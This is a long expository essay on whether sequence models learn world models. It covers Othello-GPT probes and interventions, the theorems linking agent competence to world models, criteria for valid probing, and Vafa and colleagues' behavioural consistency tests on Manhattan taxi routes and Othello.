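Li and colleagues cite several authors who held, on philosophical or mathematical grounds, that training on sequences is inherently limiting. The Othello-GPT experiments challenge that view, but they don't refute every position in the debate. The task never requires connecting a token with anything outside the game, so a critic who thinks that text alone can't connect the word "coffee" with coffee can accept all the Othello experiments and still hold that view.

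The existence proof also supports only the claim that a sequence model can learn a world model, not that language models do. How much it should raise confidence that they do depends on how similar the two cases are, and Nanda has pointed out some important differences. Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than its task needs, and no other task competes for it, so it can use much of that capacity to represent the board. A language model has to predict text about nearly everything, and tracking any one situation exactly may improve its predictions very little.

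Other differences point the opposite way. Large language models have far more parameters, and ordinary text often states what Othello transcripts leave out. A story may include the fact that the keys are in the drawer, but a list of moves never includes the fact that E4 is white. We can't tell from the comparison alone which differences matter more. Othello-GPT should change the mind of someone who thought such representations were impossible, but someone who already expected them in language models learns less from it.

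### Does a decodable state amount to understanding?

Some philosophers use results from inside networks as evidence of understanding, and they do so with more care than a headline can. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels:

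- **Conceptual understanding.** The model has one internal feature that links the many ways in which a thing can appear.
- **State-of-the-world understanding.** The model connects such features into facts, and in the "dynamic" version it updates them as the world changes.
- **Principled understanding.** The model replaces a store of separate facts with a compact mechanism that produces them.

Othello-GPT's board representation is a natural candidate for the dynamic version of the second level, because it changes with each move and the interventions show that the network uses it.

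Beckmann and Queloz can support their first level with evidence from a general-purpose language model. A 2024 study found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. The feature reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Because this evidence comes from an LLM, a claim about LLMs that rests on it doesn't substitute one system for another. However, recognizing a bridge is different from keeping track of a changing state.

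Beckmann and Queloz also say that the findings must be combined with a theory of what understanding is before they undermine the picture of LLMs as mere imitators. They ask which mechanism handles a given task in a given model, rather than placing all LLMs on one level, and they expect sophisticated mechanisms to exist alongside crude ones. Their conclusion is much narrower than "LLMs understand the world".

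The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was more sceptical. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she writes that Othello-GPT did not impress her at first, because a nonlinear probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board. The linear "mine" and "yours" probes changed her mind, and she was further persuaded when she and some collaborators tried to disprove the finding and failed. Later work suggested that the network computes its board from many local heuristics. Mitchell concluded that claims of abstract world models emerging in LLMs are "not yet supported by strong evidence", though she granted that there is some evidence for them in networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello, chess and mazes.

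The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different standards. Mitchell wants a world model to be causal, abstract and easy for the system to use. By that standard, a board assembled from hundreds of local rules falls short even if every tile is right, since the rules wouldn't help on a 10-by-10 board. Beckmann and Queloz could count the same board as state-of-the-world understanding and reserve the third level for a compact mechanism. The remaining dispute is mostly about which of these should be called "understanding", and another probe won't settle that.

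Mitchell's verdict is also limited to the strength of the published evidence in 2025 for one demanding kind of world model. Quoting it as a finding that LLMs have no world models would be an overclaim in the opposite direction.

### From broad competence to a world model

The most rigorous argument for a broad reading is a proof by Richens and colleagues that doesn't depend on board games. It shows that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned how its environment works, in the sense that anyone who can pose goals to the agent and watch its choices can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities.

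The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A single game of Othello fails the reachability condition, because discs never leave the board and earlier positions can't come back.

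The remaining assumption is about competence. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the drill", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best any agent could achieve. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least nine-tenths as often as an ideal agent.

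The proof shows how to estimate probabilities from either-or choices. For example, suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. Someone offers the robot a goal with two options: over 100 pushes, the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one option. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. If the offer is repeated with other values of k, the robot's choice will switch near 70, so an observer can estimate the probability from its choices alone.

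Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the value recovered in this way. For n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues show that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.17 if the agent can handle goals of depth 21 and 0.053 if it can handle depth 201. Greater depth can also compensate for unreliability. An agent with δ = 0.9, which might succeed only a tenth as often as an ideal one, still gives an error of at most 0.16 at depth 201.

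The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, then with δ = 0.1 and depth 201 the error can reach 0.0033, more than three times P. The agent may have learned nothing about that event and still meet the standard. This matters for any safety claim that relies on an agent having an accurate world model, since accidents are often rare.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they grew more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

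A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. The behaviour of such a "myopic" agent puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities, so the agent may have no world model of this kind. Such a model becomes necessary when an agent must plan over several steps.

Cifuentes removed two of the assumptions about the agent. The first extension allows agents that choose at random among actions, provided that δ is below 1/2. Without that limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two options every time, do at least half as well as an ideal agent and reveal nothing. The new bound, for goals of depth 2n + 1, is

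|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 201, this gives 0.079, compared with 0.053 for an agent that doesn't randomize. The second extension applies the same bound to agents that observe the state only partially. In a third result, Cifuentes uses simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, and the error shrinks faster as depth grows.

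| Result | Agent's choices | What the agent observes | Failure rate δ | Error shrinks in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Deterministic | Full state | Below 1 | 1/√n |
| Cifuentes, randomized agents | May be random | Full state | Below 1/2 | 1/√n |
| Cifuentes, partial observation | May be random | Observations only | Below 1/2 | 1/√n |
| Cifuentes, two-option goals | Deterministic | Full state | Below 1/2 | (log n)/n |

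The theorem's extension to partial observation doesn't show that a competent agent keeps a belief state, or that it has any idea where it is. The goals in the proof refer to the true states of the world, including ones the agent can't tell apart. After its first choice, an agent can pursue these goals perfectly well by moving at random, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. It only has to know which of two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the result holds even in a world where every state looks the same, and that an agent could achieve a goal there without realizing it. If the goals referred to observations instead, an ideal agent in such a world would not need to know the transition probabilities.

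The word "general" in both titles means only competence across many goals within one environment, which could be as small as the 20-state world in the experiment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge. They also say their theorem proves that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a world model, but doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan.

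Even with these limits, the theorems provide a serious argument for attributing world models in the strong sense to capable agents. The inference runs from broad competence to a world model. Citing Othello-GPT as evidence of general ability requires the reverse inference, from a model of one small world to competence in many, which neither theorem addresses. An accurate model of an environment would in principle let an agent find a good way to reach any goal there, but the agent would also need a way to plan with the model, and the model would be of no use in a different environment.

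Othello-GPT doesn't meet the theorems' starting condition either. It takes no goals as input and was trained only to predict the next move, so it is more like the myopic agents than the far-sighted ones. We can test whether a general-purpose system meets the condition in a particular environment by measuring how reliably it achieves long and varied goals there. Without that measurement, the theorems can't be used to show that the system models the environment.

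## Checking what a probe shows about a model's internals

The evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model therefore comes from probes and interventions. A high probe score can mislead in several ways, each of which needs its own check. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turned most of these checks into formal criteria in their 2025 paper on world models. All three also worked on the original Othello paper, which may be one reason the criteria suit Othello-GPT so well.

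### The criteria

The definition starts with a world, such as a game of Othello in progress. An observation function α turns a state w of that world into the network's input, here a list of moves. The early part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the rest, f₂, turns the activations into an output. A probe g reads a simplified description of the world from the activations. The network contains a world model if

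g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is the correct description, such as the board with every tile labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty". In other words, reading the board from the network must give the same result as looking at the board. Real networks only need to satisfy the equation approximately.

The probe g and the world description φ must both be simple. If g could be anything, every network that preserved its input would qualify as having a world model, because the probe could compute the description from that input itself. If φ could be anything, researchers could call whatever the probe produced a description of the world. A common choice for g is a linear function. When the world has no exact mathematical form, one suggestion for φ is a description that a person can understand.

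Meeting the equation is only the start. The table lists the further checks and the mistake that each one catches.

| Check | Condition | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Could an equally simple function read the same thing from the input? | Learned | Crediting the network with something the input already made obvious |
| How does the probe do on a random network, or with random labels? | Supports "learned" | Crediting the network with the probe's own work |
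| Could a simple function read it from the output? | Emergent | Treating something the task requires as a discovery |
| Does editing it change the output as predicted? | Causal | Assuming that the network uses everything it encodes |
| Does it hold for other inputs? | Local | Extending the result beyond the cases tested |

Like the weak sense of a world model, the criteria leave out the effects of actions.

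### Was it already easy to read from the input?

The moves determine the board, so the input to Othello-GPT already contains everything a probe could find out about the board. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is true of all probing, because an internal representation can't carry more information about something than the input does. A network can only make the information easier to read. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if a function as simple as the probe can't get the same description directly from the input.

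This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of some facts about the world, including geography. A linear probe that reads the locations of cities from a language model may be finding something that was in the text statistics all along. (The authors give a second example from the mathematics of dynamical systems, Takens's theorem.)

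*How High Is 0.6?* tests for this by training classifiers on a crude description of the input and using their score as a baseline. The useful figure is the share of the remaining gap that the probe closes:

(probe score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For places around the world, the spelling of a place's name explained 61% of the variation in coordinates. Probes on two Llama-2 language models explained 88% and 91%, so the models add information beyond spelling. For places within New York City, spelling explained 33% and the probes explained 22% and 36%, which is no evidence of an internal city map. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education or social status from a chat model were right 94–98% of the time, but a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation was right 92–98% of the time.

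In Othello-GPT, whether a tile is empty was easy to read from the start, and *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces how a few components in the first layer pass the information along. Disc colours are harder to determine. A baseline given only the tile's position and the move number was right for 62% of tiles. One also given who had placed a disc there, and when, reached about 80%. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe was right for about 99%, so the network does a good deal of computation to determine colours.

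The baseline has to be strong. The nonlinear probe for black and white closed 72% of the gap between the weaker baseline and a perfect score, but only 45% of the gap between the stronger baseline and a perfect score ((0.89 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80)). A baseline with some rough shortcuts for flips would score even higher.

### Is the probe doing the work?

A powerful probe can learn to solve a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as "noun" or "verb", from ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, and each word kept its tag in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe that gets them right must have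 memorized them. A probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could also memorize nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

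Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because random labels can produce a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task was substantially lower for probes on a random model than for probes on a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone.

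Hewitt and Liang's design also transfers poorly to Othello, because the vocabulary has only 60 tokens and even a linear probe with 512 inputs could memorize 60 random labels. Li and colleagues' original comparison with a random network is more useful, but it isn't decisive. Training might only have stored the moves in a more convenient form and left the probe to compute the flips. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe removes most of that doubt, since a weighted sum can't compute from the moves which discs have been trapped. *Agentic Large Language Models* also treats the issue as resolved.

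### Does the task force it?

If researchers train a network to judge whether reviews are favourable, they should expect to find a representation of favourability inside. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function can read the same description from the network's output. (Others use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a separate matter.)

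Othello-GPT outputs 60 scores, one for each possible move. Late in the game, a list of legal moves can't reveal the whole board, so Othello-GPT probably meets the condition there, though this is less clear in the opening. The scores could carry more information than the list, through small differences among the illegal moves. Training a linear probe on the 60 scores alone would test this directly by showing how far its accuracy falls below 99%.

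*From States to Dynamics* shows that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves in Othello-GPT, as expected of a network trained to predict legal moves. The probes could also tell apart three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied tile, trapping no discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. This result is more interesting because the network doesn't need these distinctions for its output.

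### Does the network use it?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines all of it:

f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)) for all activations z

Here φ₂ is a function that takes only the description and returns the output. The authors think completeness may be achievable in synthetic tasks, but doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT.

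Editing a tile in Othello-GPT's internal board representation changes the predicted moves as the rules require, so the representation has a causal effect on the predictions, but it probably doesn't fully explain them. Nanda and colleagues found signs of shortcuts late in the game, and Hazineh and colleagues report that their networks used the board representation only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

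Interventions can also understate how much a network relies on a representation, because an edit may leave a second copy untouched. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a copy after the sixth layer. They deleted the directions that distinguish a tile's three possible labels, then trained a new linear probe on what remained. It was 33% accurate, compared with 99.4% before the deletion, so that layer seems to hold no second linear copy. Older information can still enter through the activations at earlier moves, which the original interventions did not edit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite this as a reason editing several layers worked better than editing one.

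### Where does it hold?

A world model is "local" if the equations hold only for some states of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a 2021 study of a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a small, restricted domain. The researchers found representations of the situation described in the text, but no evidence that these explained anything when the text was about something else. Li and his colleagues speculate that for general-purpose systems, a contextual model like this "is the most we can hope to find". A claim about such a system should therefore specify the contexts in which the system was tested.

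Most of the evidence for Othello-GPT comes from games of random legal moves. Even in these games, *From States to Dynamics* reports that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58.

### How Othello-GPT computes the board

Passing these checks doesn't show how the network computes the board state. A simple program would replay the game one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. In 2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager concluded that it probably uses a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. They couldn't rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

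*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* examines one of these rules in detail. A4 is on the top edge, with B4, C4 and D4 directly below it. The rule is:

*If A4 has just been played, and B4 and C4 are not blank, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

This is a reasonable guess because a player who takes A4 often traps discs in the column below, and those discs are then "yours" from the next player's point of view. One neuron in the second layer carries out the update. A first-layer neuron detects that A4 has been played and helps switch the second-layer neuron on. If B4 is still blank, a third neuron switches the second-layer neuron off, using information that three attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the sequence) bring from earlier moves.

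The rule is sometimes wrong, because A4 may trap discs along the top row or a diagonal instead. In a sample of 50 games, B4 or C4 was blank in six when A4 was played, and the neuron correctly stayed off. In seven others, the neuron fired although at least one of the two discs was "mine". The rule was right about both tiles in 37 of the 44 games where it applied. Later layers corrected all seven mistakes. In one game, the network represented both discs as "yours" after the third layer, was undecided after the fourth and was right about both after the fifth, as one would expect if it combines many imperfect rules for each tile. But in the case that led to the discovery, this rule accounted for only 20–25% of the change in how the network represented C4, and the case study doesn't establish whether the rest of the board works the same way.

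Lin and colleagues also found neurons in later layers that detect board patterns making a particular move legal. Singh and colleagues automated the search by training a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, for each neuron to predict its activity from the labels of the tiles, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%).

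Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one particular pattern. With squares near the centre excluded, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do what the trees suggest, but in most cases the network still gave the move a sizeable probability. They infer that other mechanisms contribute.

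These two sets of findings concern different steps. The A4 rule is an approximation that helps build the network's representation of the board. The neurons in the later layers mostly use that representation to work out the legal moves, and their patterns need not be approximations. A move is legal exactly when it traps a line of opposing discs, and an 8-by-8 board has 1,036 possible lines (672 along rows and columns, and 364 along diagonals). A network with an accurate detector for each line would apply the rule for legal moves perfectly, case by case.

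### Evidence against simple rules

The main counter-evidence concerns how the network builds its representation of the board. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) expected to find neurons that each flip discs under a specific condition, such as "one disc is trapped diagonally between the new disc and C2", and he had seen convincing individual examples. He assigned neurons to rules according to how much more active they were when the rule applied. Then, for each move, he kept the neurons for the rules that applied, set the others to their average activity and checked whether the network still flipped the right discs. It did no better than when he set all the neurons to their average, except in later layers, where his method left many neurons unchanged.

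Maar calls this "mild evidence" against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He warns that he tested only one set of rules, used a loose standard for assigning neurons and may have had a bug in his code. The result could also mean that the rules exist but are spread over groups of neurons.

His alternative is a mechanism that covers the whole board, in which attention heads copy each tile's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the tile's disc. In one example, the network wrongly represented D3 as white after move 18, then corrected it at the next move using information from move 16, when the disc had turned black. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the attention layers' effect on disc colours about 82% of the time, so it captures part of the computation. The mechanism could work alongside local rules,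 with attention carrying the old board forward and neurons updating it.

### When one network learns two games

*MetaOthello* tests what happens when the rules vary. One of its variants, NoMidFlip, has the same legal-move rule as Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. The same sequence of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The researchers trained a network on 20 million games of each without labeling which was which.

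The network used largely the same board representation for both games. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers tracked which game was being played. The researchers took sequences that fit both games and looked at the moves legal in only one. Of the probability the network gave those moves, 48% went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit one way raised this share to 68%, and pushing it the other way cut it to 1%.

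Disabling the circuit hardly affected overall performance. The model still put 96.4% of its probability on valid moves, down from 99.9%. But the probability it put on moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. A standard next-token test could easily fail to detect the loss of the circuit that determines which rules apply.

A more distant variant, DelFlank, removes trapped discs and has a different rule for legal moves. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expected about 19,500 to still fit both DelFlank and Othello at move 5, and only about 19 at move 10. On sequences that did fit both, a probe for the Othello board was right about 99% of the time, and one for the DelFlank board only about 67%. This is a clear case of a local world model. The network tracked the DelFlank board well in ordinary DelFlank games but largely dropped it on these shared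 sequences, apparently because training almost never required it there.

### Do heuristics add up to a world model?

Under the 2025 criteria, a network can have a world model however it arrives at the board, because the defining equation compares the board that a probe reads with the true board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network may combine a world model with brittle heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and concludes from the probes and interventions that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game. Mitchell's stricter standard, which requires an abstract model, leads to the opposite conclusion.

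Finding local rules is weaker evidence against a general method than it may seem. The network has eight layers to process up to 60 moves, so it has to work on many tiles at once, and even an exact solution written by hand would probably look like a large collection of local checks. It matters more whether the rules are accurate and together cover every case. Unfamiliar positions partly test this. A network with a general rule for trapping discs should handle a capture absent from its training data anywhere on the board, whereas a network with a separate rule for each place should fail wherever it had no chance to learn one. The second network should also fail where several imperfect rules go wrong together and later layers can't correct all the errors.

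The best-known tests of generalization don't distinguish between these accounts. Removing every game that opens with C5 still leaves millions of games that contain nearly all the same local patterns. The "unnatural" boards can't occur in a legal game, but they differ from ordinary boards by only one tile, so most of their lines are familiar too. In *MetaOthello*, a network trained on both Othello and a version of it with scrambled tokens represented the two boards the same way, up to a rotation. This shows that the representation doesn't depend on the names of the squares, but a set of rules tied to particular squares could be rotated just as easily.

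A better test would hold out one type of capture from training. For example, researchers could remove every training game in which a move flips six discs along the top edge, but keep those with such captures along the other three edges. If the network still updated the top edge correctly after such a move, that would be good evidence that it had learned a rule for the whole board. If it failed only there, its rules would be local, and its average score on random games would barely reflect the failure because captures that long are rare.

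## Checking whether a model's behaviour fits one consistent world

A network whose rules fail in only a few places can still average a very high score on the next-token test. Researchers can sometimes find these failures without looking inside the network, by comparing its predictions after many different histories and checking whether a single world could account for all of them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into a set of tests that use only the model's outputs.

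### A model that ignores the board

The first example is a variant of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns and continue until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if the column is already full, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

Suppose a model ignores the game entirely and gives each column a probability of 1/7 on every turn. If the columns are 1,000 high, each can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000. The share of states in which no column is full is

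(1000/1001)^7 ≈ 0.993

Every move is legal in over 99% of states, so the model's prediction is valid in those states even though the model has no information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model gives a non-zero probability to exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history, it also gets every longer continuation right. The proof requires this to hold without exception and for the full set of legal tokens, whereas the usual next-token test checks only the top prediction. A model that scores 99% on that test may still be very different from the correct one.

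The test fails here because two states can allow the same next moves but different later ones. If a column holds 997 discs on one board and 990 on another, a player can add three more discs to it on either board, but a fourth is legal only on the second. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest sequence that separates them is four moves long, and about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

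### Defining a state by what can follow

The tests apply to worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. The automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and a token. Othello and a street map are both such worlds.

*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a two-state automaton that reads a string of 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The strings 10110 and 1 both lead to "odd". If the same digits are then added to the end of each string, the automaton always reaches the same state for both.

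The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, generalizes this. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is either valid after both or invalid after both. The smallest automaton for a set of valid sequences has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. This makes it possible to define the state of a world entirely by what can happen next. A model that fits the world must then meet two requirements:

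- **Sequence compression.** Two histories that reach the same state must allow the same continuations.
- **Sequence distinction.** Two histories that reach different states must differ in at least one continuation, which may be long.

### Precision and recall

To score distinction, Vafa and colleagues take two histories that lead to different states. Let D be the set of continuations that are valid after the first history but not after the second. The boundary B contains the continuations in D that become invalid only at their last token. D_m and B_m are the corresponding sets according to the model. Then

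recall = |B ∩ D_m| / |B|

precision = |B_m ∩ D| / |B_m|

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

For example, take the Connect-4 variant with two columns, L and R, that hold two discs each. After the history "L", there is room for one more disc in L and two in R. After the history "R", there is room for two in L and one in R. The boundary contains three continuations that are legal after "L" but not after "R": RR, RLR and LRR.

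A model that gets RR right but accepts RLR and LRR after both histories has a recall of 1/3. If it also accepts LL after "L" and rejects it after "R", which is backwards, its own boundary contains RR and LL. Only RR is a real difference, so its precision is 1/2. The model that ignores the board accepts everything after every history, so its recall is 0.

Compression uses pairs of histories that reach the same state, such as LR and RL, which both leave one disc in each column. There are no real differences to find, so recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories, and 0 if it accepts at least one continuation after only one of them.

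Trained networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so the tests need a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens gets a probability above 1%. For the compression test, they sample 30 continuations from the model after one history and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. A single rejection gives the pair a score of 0. This rule is strict. If rejections were independent, a rejection rate of 2.3% per continuation would bring the average score down to about 0.50, since 0.977^30 ≈ 0.50.

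### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions from one to the other. The researchers trained networks on three sets of routes: 2.9 million shortest paths between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides; 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which they varied street lengths to imitate traffic; and 91 million random walks.

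The networks' routes for new pairs of start and destination were valid 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. The table gives the networks' scores on the older tests and the new ones.

| Training routes | Next-token test | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
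| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-token scores are rounded, and no network was perfect. Comparing longer continuations can also reveal errors that comparing only the next token misses. The random-walk network's compression precision was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token, but 50% when they compared whole continuations.

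They then tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, kept the intersections in their true places and added a false street only when a route couldn't otherwise continue. The random-walk network's map still contained streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and streets that passed over others like flyovers. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

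Detours had more practical consequences. At each step, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one. Random detours could be any legal turn, while adversarial detours used the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. A valid route to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of the network's routes that were still valid.

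| Training routes and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random walks, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The two navigation models trained on shortest paths failed when detours replaced a tenth of their turns, but the model trained on random walks still completed 97% of its routes when random detours replaced half of its turns. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* therefore overstates the result when it reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

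The low scores of the shortest-path networks also come partly from their training data. A network that had learned shortest paths perfectly would give almost no probability to a legal turn that led away from the destination, and the tests would count this as rejecting a valid move. Its training data would also include no rides that went off course. The scores show that these networks can't recover from a wrong turn, but not whether this is because their internal map is wrong or because they weren't trained on such rides.

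The choice of threshold also affects the scores. In a smaller set of tests, the random-walk network's compression precision was 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1% and 0.79 with 0.01%. At 0.01%, its distinction scores were still 1.00 for precision and 0.97 for recall. A threshold of 0.0001% raised compression precision to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the network seemed to accept nearly everything. No threshold gave a perfect result, and the network could fairly be described as half right or mostly right depending on which one was used.

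### A good map and a lost driver

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map. Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network.

They could read 99.6% of the intersections from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move then led to the destination in at least one ride. To look for streets, they inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the network a move and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct intersection's representation grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. This last test concerns the effects of actions,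 so it is evidence for a world model in the strong sense, although the model is less complete than the figures for single intersections suggest.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the wrong turns to how the network tracks its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions of a small part of its activation space. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the representation of another can become stronger, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the current intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations, so many of these mix-ups don't cause an illegal turn.

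The map-drawing test makes the harmful ones more likely. The test's rides typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training, and 8.5% included an illegal move. Removing the interference from the position signal cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

Beckmann and colleagues' results for compression are the most damaging to the original interpretation. A low score is supposed to mean that the network treats two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places. But in all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network's activations represented the correct intersection after both routes. For this network, the score mostly measures how hard the rest of the route is. When they kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations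 longer, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network still represented the shared intersection correctly in 99.8% of cases.

These findings undermine the inference from inconsistent outputs to an inconsistent map, at least for the random-walk network. The failures still matter, because a passenger who follows the directions takes the same wrong turn whether the network has a bad map or has a good one but tracks its position incorrectly.

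A different kind of training might reduce the problem. Ordinary next-token training doesn't force a network to summarize its history in one consistent state, because the network can directly use any earlier token. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) therefore also train the network to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next token. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, each internal state contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. They retrained on the Manhattan random walks and report a more consistent reconstructed map.

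### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original Othello networks, with very different results.

| Othello network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic network also handled detours better. The championship network completed 5% of games without an illegal move when random legal moves replaced 10% of its choices. The synthetic network completed at least 96% at every detour rate up to 50%, even when the replacements were the legal moves to which it assigned the lowest probability.

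For the synthetic network, behavioural tests agree with the probes and interventions. Anyone who cites the Manhattan study as evidence that sequence models don't learn world models should also mention this result, and citations of Othello-GPT should specify the version.

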